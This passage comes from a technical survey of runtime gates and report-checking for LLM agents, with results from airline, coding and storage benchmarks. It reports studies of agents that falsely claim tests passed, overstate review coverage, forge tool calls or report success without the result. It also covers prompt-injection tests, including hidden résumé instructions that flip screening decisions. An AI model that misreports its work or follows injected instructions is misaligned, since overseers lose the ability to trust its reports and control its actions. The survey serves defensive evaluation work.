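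pass_k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

A task with four successes in five attempts has a pass_1 of 80%, a pass_2 of 6/10 = 60%, and a pass_5 of zero.

| Attempts that must all succeed (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

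The last column shows that the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 4 of the 50 tasks without gates and on 13 with them. This is arguably a more useful gain than the 12 points in the first column, although 13 reliable tasks out of 50 is still far too few for a real airline.

If the gates caused the improvement, most of it should appear in tasks where they rejected something. In the 26 tasks with at least one rejection, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 were in the first group.

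The gate should read the database instead of the conversation because customers can lie. In one task, the customer gives false information, including a false time, to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several settings of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without gates did so in at most one of 16.

In another task, the gate repeatedly rejected the agent's call, and the agent never found a plan that complied. All five runs failed. The database was safe, but the customer got no help, so a gate also needs a rule that hands stalled runs to a person.

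### Auditing each gate

Reddy and colleagues also examined each rejection, pooled over several runs. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's solution to the task did not include that call. The audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that was not in the main test.

| Gate | Calls rejected | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
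| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate never blocked a correct call, but the baggage gate was nearly always wrong, even though the same people wrote both as fixed code from the same policy. An average over the whole set would have hidden this difference.

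The last column shows how success changed when the team removed one of the five gates. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain, because it is the only one whose removal lowered success. But the drop was only two points, and removing the equally precise passenger gate appeared to raise success. Changes this small could easily be noise, since the main result is uncertain by eight or nine points in either direction. The counts of correct and false blocks are better evidence.

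### A newer model, and two settings without a gain

With GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates rejected calls in 43 of 250 runs, so this much stronger model still attempted writes that the rules forbade. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o mini because the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the team did not repeat the test on new seeds. In three tasks the gates rejected calls and success fell, which suggests that gates chosen for one model can hinder another.

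The gates did not help in two other settings. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 with the gates. Most of that drop came from a bug in a gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, a gate that checked whether the requested tool existed rejected nothing in 200 tasks. Bad calls in that benchmark mostly return errors anyway.

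The experiment has several limits:

- The gain comes from one domain. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, rules that code can decide and tasks that tempt the agent to break them, and did not find one.
- They wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, with no set of unseen tasks.
- They did not test whether putting the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.
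- The agent received a reason with each rejection, so part of the gain may come from the advice instead of the block.

The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The same gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks picked because they contained many violations.

### Two further tests on the same benchmark

Zhang and colleagues offer a partial comparison between blocking an agent's actions and only advising it. They built a gate from the same airline policy and ran it with a model of 235 billion parameters. The gate raised the success rate from 39% to 54%. Showing the agent the relevant state without blocking anything raised it to 52%, and a warning that the agent could override raised it to 49%. Most of the gain may therefore be available without enforcement. Unlike the other two methods, the gate let through no writes that broke a rule. However, 35% of runs still contained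 a wrong write, down from 54%, because a write can comply with every rule and be wrong for the task.

A smaller model in the same study rarely attempted forbidden writes, and the gate had no effect on it. Before building a gate, a team should count how often its agent attempts the actions the gate would block.

Palumbo and colleagues tested their own system, FORGE, with three frontier models. Each model attempted every airline task four times with and without gates. With gates, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Reddy and colleagues also reported a gain with GPT-5.2, which has not been replicated. The FORGE result makes that gain more credible, although the two studies used different rules.

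The gain was again concentrated in the combinations of task and model where FORGE rejected at least one call. In those 33 combinations, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it was 84.8% with and without the gates. These models also recovered well from rejections, completing the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs that contained one. Together, the three studies provide good evidence that gates help on this airline benchmark, but little evidence about other domains.

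### Four kinds of rule

The cancellation rule can be checked using only one call and the current database. Other rules depend on earlier steps in the run, so the harness has to keep a record of them.

| Kind of rule | What the harness keeps | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | Nothing beyond the call and the current data | No cancellation of an uninsured economy ticket after 24 hours |
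| Order over time | Earlier calls and their results | No access to a booking before the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Which earlier messages and results each step drew on | No email to one customer that draws on another's record |
| Required evidence | What the agent has looked at | No rebooking before the agent has read the fare rules for the new ticket |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules about single calls. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or have the model reconsider.

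The researchers tested the rule language on a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. One rule blocked pouring unless the target was on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of dangerous tasks, depending on the type of danger. With rules, it carried out none, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The zero is a best case because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same dangers.

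*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's tool calls. One rule lets a shop's agent open an order only if an earlier call has identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C passes the rule, the run so far and the proposed call to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call before the tool runs and has the model generate another.

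On retail and airline tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% mostly follows from the design, which blocks every forbidden call. The rise in task success, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, is more informative.

Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen later, such as closing a file after opening it. Blocking actions can't enforce these rules, as Schneider's theory predicts. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error.

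Ordinary success scores can miss steps taken in the wrong order. Palumbo and colleagues searched 1,368 retail runs that had no gates and found 17 in which the agent looked up product data before identifying the customer, although the policy requires identification first. The benchmark gave 13 of them full marks because the final database was correct.

FORGE handles the third kind of rule, information flow. It records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier ones that could have influenced it. One rule blocks an email to an outside recipient if the record traces it back to both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Either source alone is acceptable. A gate that checks only the email can't apply this rule, because the agent may have reworded the sensitive content.

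The record can span several agents. In a five-agent system that researches drug side effects, only one agent may query the US drug regulator's database, and it needs new approval in each session. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. All answers were correct in both conditions. Average time per run rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE because the agent had to request approval after each rejection.

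These rules can block much more legitimate work when untrusted text is everywhere. On AgentDojo, the test of resistance to malicious instructions, Palumbo and colleagues' rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. But when nobody was attacking, the agent completed only 62.5% of its legitimate tasks, down from 83.7%. A stricter policy, which blocked nearly every consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, lowered task completion to 33.2%. An airline might accept that drop for bank transfers but not for seat changes.

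The fourth kind of rule concerns edits made too early. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, which holds back a coding agent's edit until the agent has looked at the relevant code. A typical condition is that, before changing a function, the agent must have viewed the other functions that call it. ECLoop uses code to find those callers and search the trace for evidence that the agent opened them, and it doesn't accept the agent's claim to have looked.

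On 500 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised the share fixed from 56.2% to 68.0% for GPT-5 mini and from 75.8% to 80.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. It also used fewer tokens, probably because the agents put less effort into bad edits. The comparison between blocking and advice alone is clearer here than in the airline studies. In a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5 mini fixed 68 with the full system and 58 when it received the list of missing evidence but nothing blocked its edits.

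After holding the same edit three times, ECLoop lets it through and records what was missing. With GPT-5 mini, the agent using ECLoop fixed 68 bugs that the plain agent missed and failed on 9 that the plain agent fixed. Xu and colleagues trace those 9 failures to edits released this way. Releasing an edit is reasonable when tests and reviewers come afterwards, but a refund should stay on hold by default.

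The four kinds overlap in practice. An AgentSpec condition is ordinary Python code that can read the whole run, so a programmer could use it to write a rule about order. The specialised languages mainly make such rules shorter and easier to analyse. The simplest language that can express the company's rules is probably the best choice, because whoever audits the gate has to read those rules.

### Who writes the rules

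A person can write the rules directly from the policy fairly quickly. For *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's calls against formal rules, preparing the rules for each of three benchmarks took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking generated output. The team also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing its results. These corrections are sensible in practice, but they make the final scores somewhat better than those of a first attempt.

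A model can also draft the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the household robot from descriptions of the dangers and a few examples. They report 95.6% precision and 71.0% recall. The precision figure is hard to interpret because the paper also describes it as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is normally called recall.

Some of the rules o1 wrote were too broad, and others were too narrow. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, it banned all pouring, including watering plants. A model writing rules for an airline could similarly turn "refunds need a valid reason" into a ban on all refunds. Another of o1's rules did not flag a kettle full of wine as unsafe to put on a stove. In a test with a coding agent, o1's rules protected the sensitive files named in the examples but missed similar ones.

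ECLoop limits this risk by having the model propose conditions, then discarding any that code can't connect to a real part of the program. This removes conditions that are impossible to test, but it doesn't remove irrelevant ones or add missing ones. For rules translated from a written policy, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. Software can then search the rules for contradictions and redundancies before anyone uses them.

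Developers also need to test a gate against something other than its own rules, because a gate scored with its own rules will always look perfect. *NOMOS* (2026), which converts written policies into gates, counts violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. *LEANGUARD* (2026) replays recorded runs through its rules to find the calls that the rules would have rejected. A replay can't show whether the customer consented, so this method undercounts unauthorized calls.

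Once a person has approved a rule that a model drafted, the model plays no part in applying it. Other designs have a model judge each call as it happens, but in Im's study these model-based gates did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. Zhang and colleagues found that such a gate can do harm. They enforced a model's judgement about which actions were due on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent acts when a cue appears in ordinary text. A small agent's success rate fell from 63% to 55%, and about 17 of the 22 actions that the gate refused in each run were correct.

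### Putting the rule inside the tool

The airline could instead build the eligibility test into the cancellation tool, so that the tool rejects ineligible cancellations itself. Reddy and colleagues consider this a proper alternative to a gate. The rule then applies to every program that calls the tool, including an agent added later without gates. The tool can also check eligibility and change the booking in one database transaction, so the record can't change between the two steps.

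The tool can't always enforce the rules itself. The booking system may belong to a supplier that won't change it, or human staff may use the same tool and have permission to make exceptions. The tool also receives only the call, so it can't check whether the customer agreed to the fee or whether an untrusted document suggested the refund. Those checks belong in the harness, which has the conversation and the trace.

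A self-enforcing tool doesn't necessarily enforce every rule. Palumbo and colleagues found that the retail tools accept an address change after the agent has modified the items in an order, although the policy forbids that sequence. With FORGE, average success on all 114 retail tasks rose from 86.3% to 87.4%, a smaller gain than in the airline tasks. This fits Reddy and colleagues' finding that gates add little where the tools already do most of the enforcement.

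A gate on the agent's calls cannot enforce every required action. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that some steps in the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench use tools that only the customer can operate. The agent can only ask the customer to take those steps.

Designers can also leave the dangerous option out of a tool. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. If the refund tool offered just those two choices and looked up the account itself, the agent could not request the PayPal transfer.

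## Checking the agent's account of what it did and why

A gate can stop a forbidden cancellation, but the customer sees only the agent's message: "I have cancelled R7 and refunded €420. Your insurance covers cancellation due to illness." The airline's staff may also read only that message, and an agent that picks up the case next week will probably start from it.

Such a message can contain three kinds of statement, which need different evidence.

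| Statement about | Example | What can test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | "I ran the tests" | The trace | Whether the step achieved anything |
| What resulted | "The booking is cancelled" | A fresh read of the booking record | Whether the customer needed this result |
| Why | "Because the fare is non-refundable" | The fare record, for the fact cited | Whether this fact decided the matter |

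One sentence can make two of these statements. "I have cancelled R7" could mean that the agent called the cancellation tool or that the booking is now cancelled, so the harness should test both.

### Matching claims to the trace

The matching procedure has five steps:

1. Get a list of claims. The harness can require the agent to submit them as data alongside its message, with the action, its object, any number, and the trace entry that supports the claim. Otherwise a model has to extract the claims from the prose, which adds errors of its own.
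2. Link each claim to a trace entry that shows the same kind of action on the same object. Opening a file doesn't support a claim to have edited it.
3. Compare the names, counts and results in the claim with those in the entry.
4. If the claim is about a result, read the data back from the system that holds it.
5. Mark every remaining claim *unresolved*. The agent then has to supply evidence, reword the claim or delete it before the message goes out.

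When the agent claims that something did not happen, the check reverses the second step. "I did not change the payment code" passes if the trace shows no writes to those files. A script can change files without naming them, so comparing the files before and after the run is safer.

The procedure needs a trace that the agent can't alter. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites a finding by METR, an evaluation group, that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from one 2026 incident showed clear evidence of forged tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a defence in which the harness signs a receipt for every tool call with a key that the model never receives. A claim that cites a nonexistent receipt number refers to a call that never happened.

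A genuine receipt can still be irrelevant to the claim. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore stores each claim together with the exact passage that supports it, the version of the source, and the steps that came before.

Even simple matching can find errors. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) automatically checked ten fixes that agents in a live system had reported, testing whether the named code existed and was in use at the stated location. Four of the ten failed, two of them because the report gave the wrong location. Ten claims are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a wrong location doesn't prove that the fix is missing.

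### "All tests pass"

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a coding session that ended with the report "All tests pass." None of the twelve actions in the log ran a test. Some read files, and the rest were commands that searched the text of the test files.

A rule that only looked for the word "test" in the commands could have accepted those searches. The rule needs a list of the commands that run this project's tests:

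When an agent claims that all tests passed, a rule-based check can search the trace for entries that executed one of the known test commands. If there are none and no unknown script ran, the check rejects the claim because no test runner was started. If an unknown script did run, the check marks the claim as unresolved, since that script may have run the tests.

    t = last entry in runs
    if code changed after t:        REJECT "tests are older than the code"
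    if t ran only some tests:       REJECT "partial run"
    if t.output is cut or filtered: UNRESOLVED "full result missing"
    if t reports any failure:       REJECT "tests failed"
    if t.passed == 0:               REJECT "no test ran"
    if t.skipped > 0:               UNRESOLVED "some tests were skipped"
    otherwise:                      PASS
```

In this session, the check stops at the second test and rejects the claim. The harness can return the reason to the agent, which must then run the tests or withdraw the claim.

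The later lines deal with less obvious errors. Luo and colleagues likewise count a command as verification only if it gathers evidence after the finished work exists, so a test run from before the last edit doesn't count. Checks can also mistake skipped tests for passes. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of automatically written checks, had to drop 35 tasks from an existing test suite because the suite's own parser did this.

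An agent can also misreport a result because it filtered out the relevant output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran a code-quality tool and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked and included "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. The exit code may not reveal such errors, because when a command's output is piped to a filter, a Unix shell normally returns the filter's exit code instead of the command's.

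A passing check establishes only that these tests passed on this version of the code. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a plugin passed a startup test against a simulated client in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents. Builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available during development averaged 9.9 on cases the builder had not seen.

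### How accurate real reports are

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. A model extracted 20,641 claims from the agents' final messages. About 63% of the claims were about actions, 32% about outcomes, and 5% about things the agent had not done.

The matching process applied rules before using a model. If a claim named a file or command, code linked it to the first log entry that contained the same text. Rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and a model decided another 52.8%.

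The adjudicator model marked too many of the agents' claims as supported. When the researchers coded 99 of the claims it had judged by hand, without seeing its verdicts, they found support in the log for 36, while the model had marked 66 as supported. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.19). The combined method found no support for 35.3% of claims, but the researchers draw no conclusion from that figure because the adjudicator accepted claims too easily. The hand check didn't cover the verdicts from rules, which may also contain errors. As described, the rule would link "I edited the settings file" to a log entry that only opened the file.

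Reports also leave out most actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. A report that listed every action would be useless, but the harness can add the few that readers most need to know about. Only 0.3% of all actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletion. Listing all of these would hardly lengthen the reports, since there was only about one for every five sessions.

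When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. A check should therefore never use the plan as evidence that a step happened.

Yang and colleagues manually compared 435 work reports from the same collection with their session records. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported one, in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of these had two or more. They did not count a claim as unfaithful if they could not settle it from the record, so the true share may be higher.

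They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Some claims fall into more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example | Could a rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after pushing the work to the wrong branch | If the task states what counts as done |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks reported, 10 in the directory | Usually, by recounting |
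| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A guess about a bug presented as its cause | Rarely |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the old version | Often, by comparing versions |

The first row matters most. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, as it said, but the user's pull request (a proposal to merge code) drew on a different branch. Comparing the report with the trace would not reveal this error, but code could check whether the pull request's latest version matched the one the agent pushed. That check is possible only because the user had named the pull request. For a request like "make the page nicer", someone has to decide what counts as finished before code can check it.

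Yang and colleagues also built a model-based detector, FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It takes the report and the session record up to that point, picks out the claims, and checks them for the kinds of error in the table. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

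This is far better than the adjudicator did, but the reason is unclear because the two studies used different models, inputs and claims. Its score may also be too high, because the researchers designed the detector from other sessions in the same collection, and their labels may share some of its errors. In one false alarm, a report stated that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent before, and the command normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked afterwards. A fixed rule that required separate confirmation of every effect would make this mistake much more often.

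### Reviews that skipped files

An agent can also mislead by reporting only part of the truth. Smyth and colleagues measured this with OverclaimBench, in which agents review sets of files for tasks such as auditing a billing service's security or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set is small enough for the model to process at once. Twelve models attempted each of five tasks 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

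Code checked which files each agent had looked at. It counted a file as touched if at least one line found in no other file of the set appeared in the output of any tool, including tools used by helper agents. This standard is generous, since one line out of thousands is enough, but agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. 409 reports described the review as complete, and 213 didn't mention the gap. The other 152 disclosed it. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

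The coverage figure comes from a rule, but the 80.4% depends on an LLM judge. Claude Opus 4.8 received the list of untouched files and the agent's report, then decided whether the report claimed full coverage, admitted the gap or left it out. In a second judgement, the same model decided whether the report mentioned defects that the researchers had planted in the files.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but they at least warned their readers. These rates pool five tasks of different difficulty, which may explain some of the differences. The link between reading and finding defects is much clearer, as agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output and 1.8% when they had not.

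A company could run most of this check without a judge. If the agent must list the files it reviewed, code can reject any report that lists a file the agent never touched. The list won't show which files the agent left out, so the harness should add its own count to every report, such as "opened 31 of 48 files". It should also add the share of lines read, because 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the text.

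Telling agents to delegate is a poor substitute. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring them to use helper agents raised coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult, so their rates probably overstate the problem for simpler work.

### Reading the data back

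The trace shows that the agent called the refund tool and that the tool accepted the call, but confirming that the customer has the money requires checking the payment system. A read-back does this by fetching the current record after the action and comparing it with the expected result.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, compared this with other ways of deciding whether a task is complete. Their agents worked with a live storage service spread over several sites, where changes take time to travel. One task was to copy a file to another site and the other was to delete a file everywhere, both within 30 seconds. Seven models attempted each task eight times. The researchers then applied five methods to the same runs:

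- Self-report accepts the task if the agent reports that it is complete.
- Call monitoring accepts it unless a call fails or the service raises an alarm.
- The LLM judge reads the agent's tool calls and final answer.
- A single read-back checks the stored data once, when the agent reports.
- A repeated read-back checks the data every three seconds until the deadline.

| Method | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
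|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Call monitoring | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| LLM judge | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Single read-back | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated read-back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the repeated read-back decided which runs had failed. Call monitoring did badly because a call can succeed without producing the result. When the researchers slowed the transfers so that no copy could arrive in time, call monitoring still accepted 47 of 56 runs. The judge was too strict, unlike the lenient judges in Im's and Advani's studies, and accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. A single read-back worked well for copies but poorly for deletions, perhaps because a file can disappear from the directory while a site still holds its data.

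In 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had read data back before reporting. Six times it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. Five times it took the start of the transfer as proof that the file had arrived, and four times it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. Code that compares the size of the file at the destination with the expected size avoids all of these mistakes.

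Orzechowski and colleagues then used the repeated read-back as a gate on the agent's report. If the check failed, the harness either waited or ran the agent again with the correct destination. Of 112 copying runs, half of them with slowed transfers, 109 ended in a confirmed copy and three ended with an explicit statement that the result was unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 confirmations. The gate doesn't speed up transfers, and every slowed run still missed its first deadline. For the two Claude models with recorded charges, the gate added 5% to 17% to the cost.

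What a check reads matters as much as when it reads it. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate a computer, includes a case in which the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other checking methods passed the run, although the app's media store contained the extra clips. In another case, both methods marked a correct run as failed because only the app's database showed that the playlist was in the right order.

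For R7, the harness should read the booking's status and the refund's amount and destination from the airline's systems. If the booking is cancelled but the payment has not gone through yet, the message can read "I have cancelled R7 and requested a refund of €420." The harness can send a second message when the payment record changes, or alert a person if it doesn't change within the normal time.

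### When the stated reason leaves out the cause

The last sentence of the agent's message, about insurance and illness, gives a reason. Doubts about such statements predate LLMs. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's coherent explanations of their own behaviour may have little to do with what determined it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that the reasoning a language model writes before its answer can leave out what drove that answer. Chen and colleagues reported the same problem in 2025 for models trained to reason at length.

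One way to check an agent's stated reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, had a GPT-4o-based agent answer questions, then reversed the first step of its written reasoning and let it continue from there. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, yet the final answer barely changed. The answer stayed the same for 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions.

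The evidence is weak. The model is old, and although the paper describes 500 questions, its overall rate of 77% comes from 30 pieces of reasoning. The agent also often noticed the planted contradiction and corrected it in a later step, so the corrected reasoning may well have produced the answer in those cases.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, offer more convincing evidence, because they knew what had changed the decision. They had four models screen job applications, then added instructions from people with no authority to give them, such as a line hidden in a résumé. In 93 of 2,191 comparisons, the instruction reversed the decision. All 93 reversals came with a new problem in the justification, such as a contradiction with the résumé. In one example, the model changed its decision from "reject" to "shortlist", its assessment of the requirements from "not met" to "met",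 and its explanation to match.

The figure of 93 out of 93 is not very surprising, because the résumé's evidence had not changed and almost any justification for the opposite decision had to conflict with that evidence or the rules. The example is still useful for designing checks, because the new decision and the new reason agreed with each other, and only a comparison with the résumé could reveal the problem. In another eight cases, the model kept its original decision but its justification gained a new error, which a check on decisions alone would miss.

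### Reason codes

A rule can check little in a free-text explanation. A reason code is a label from a fixed list, and each one comes with conditions a program can test and a list of the actions the label permits. The agent can still explain itself to the customer in its own words, but it has to choose a code first.

| Code | Conditions | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Fare not refundable | Economy fare, booked over 24 hours ago, flight still operating, no valid insurance | Refuse |
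| Flight cancelled | The airline cancelled a flight in this booking | Cancel and refund |
| Insured illness | Insurance valid for this booking, and a quoted message in which the customer reports illness | Cancel and refund |
| Approved exception | Approval on file from a member of staff with the authority to give it | Whatever the approval covers |

The harness then checks that the code is on the list, that its conditions hold in the current data, and that the trace contains the action the code permits and no other. The last check finds contradictions, such as a refund issued under the code "fare not refundable".

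The agent's message about R7 corresponds to "insured illness". The customer never mentioned an illness, so the agent has no customer message to quote as support. If it invents a quote, the quote check rejects it. If it quotes a real message about something else, a judge has to notice that the quote doesn't support the claim.

The last row of the table follows a distinction that Roy and colleagues make. When a manager waives a requirement, the decision changes but the candidate's qualifications don't. If an agent records "insured" for an uninsured customer who received a goodwill refund, the record is false, and the next agent may rely on it.

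The agent should submit the code before it acts, so that a gate can use it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that compares the agent's explanation with facts it holds independently, such as the current policy and a trusted description of the tool, and decides how the call may run. If one of those facts is missing, the gateway doesn't accept the agent's assertion in its place.

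There is little evidence on how well rules detect bad reasons. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played poker and stated their reasons in structured fields before each move. A fixed rule looked for contradictions and missing statements, using quantities such as the estimated chance of winning. Over 2,427 decisions, the rule flagged 21% of the explanations as rationalizations, while LLM auditors that read the full record flagged 43%. The gap was widest after shared cards were dealt, when the decisions became harder. *TriEx* attributes the gap to vague or weakly grounded explanations that break no explicit rule.

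Neither figure is an error rate, since nobody established which explanations were bad. The rule also flagged all 278 high-risk moves, which made up more than half of its flags, so it may have been detecting risky moves more than poor explanations. A team that writes such a rule should check whether it ever passes a risky move with a good explanation.

### A true reason that isn't the cause

A justification can pass all of these tests and still not be the reason the agent acted. Suppose the agent refuses a refund with the code "fare not refundable". The fare is non-refundable, the other conditions hold, and the trace contains no refund. But the agent may refuse nearly everyone who writes a short message and then pick a code that fits.

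Similarly, Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model can accurately predict a person's choice and give a plausible reason for it without showing that the reason produced the choice. Wang proposes asking whether a weaker system would pass the same test. A program could pass a check of its reason codes by deciding on some irrelevant cue, then searching the list for any code whose conditions happen to hold.

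Changing the cited fact is a more demanding test. In a copy of the booking system, the airline can make the ticket refundable, leave everything else the same, and run the case several times, since an agent's decisions vary between runs. If the agent refuses just as often, the fare probably wasn't what decided the case. If it refuses less often, the fare made a difference, but other things may have as well. The airline would have to suspect that message length matters and vary it separately to discover that short messages get more refusals.

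## Measuring the checks and keeping them working

Before the airline lets its cancellation gate refuse anyone, it should find out how often the gate is right, how much it misses, and whether the agent handles more requests correctly with it. This takes six steps:

1. Run the check on real traffic without blocking. The check records its verdict and the data behind it, and existing controls stay in place.
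2. Label a random sample of the calls it rejected and another of the calls it passed. The people who label them shouldn't see the verdicts.
3. Compute precision from the first sample and estimate recall from both.
4. Decide what happens on a rejection, such as a warning, a new attempt, review by a person, or a block.
5. Switch the check on, at first for a small share of the traffic.
6. Rerun the agent on the same tasks with and without the check, several times each, and compare task success.

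The first step also exposes faults in the check itself. In live tests of *LEANGUARD*, 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls were stopped by faults in the software that supplies the gate with data, rather than by a rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found a bug in their rules, which treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval. "Slack" contains those letters, so unrelated chat tools counted as approvals. Fixing this and a similar error raised the share of attacks detected from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms.

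### Perfect precision, low recall

A small simulation of a citation checker called Ancestor shows why a team also needs to label the items that pass. The checker starts each citation at 100 points and subtracts penalties for the source's age, features of its web domain, and suspicious content. It rejects citations that score below a fixed threshold. The simulation drew 100 times from a mix of real and fabricated entries.

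| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 19 | 33 | 52 |
| Real | 0 | 48 | 48 |

precision = 19 / 19 = 1.00

recall = 19 / 52 = 0.37

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.54

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which hides the difference between them. A check with a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 1.00 would have the same F1 but block nearly two good citations for every bad one.

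Ancestor's rejections were reliable, but 33 of the 81 entries it passed (41%) were fabricated, compared with 52% of all entries. An agent that treated a pass as approval would have accepted all 33.

The test was very artificial. Its author wrote the fabricated entries by hand, their ages differed from those of the real ones, and the keyword rules targeted blatant misinformation. Fabricated health claims without the keywords often passed. The perfect precision is also less certain than it looks, because a check that wrongly rejects 6% of real citations would still accept all 48 about one time in 20.

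Ancestor records each penalty and score, and these records showed why the fabricated entries passed. Their penalties were too small to reach the threshold, and no content rule applied. A registry lookup would be a sensible next addition.

### Three illustrations with invented rates

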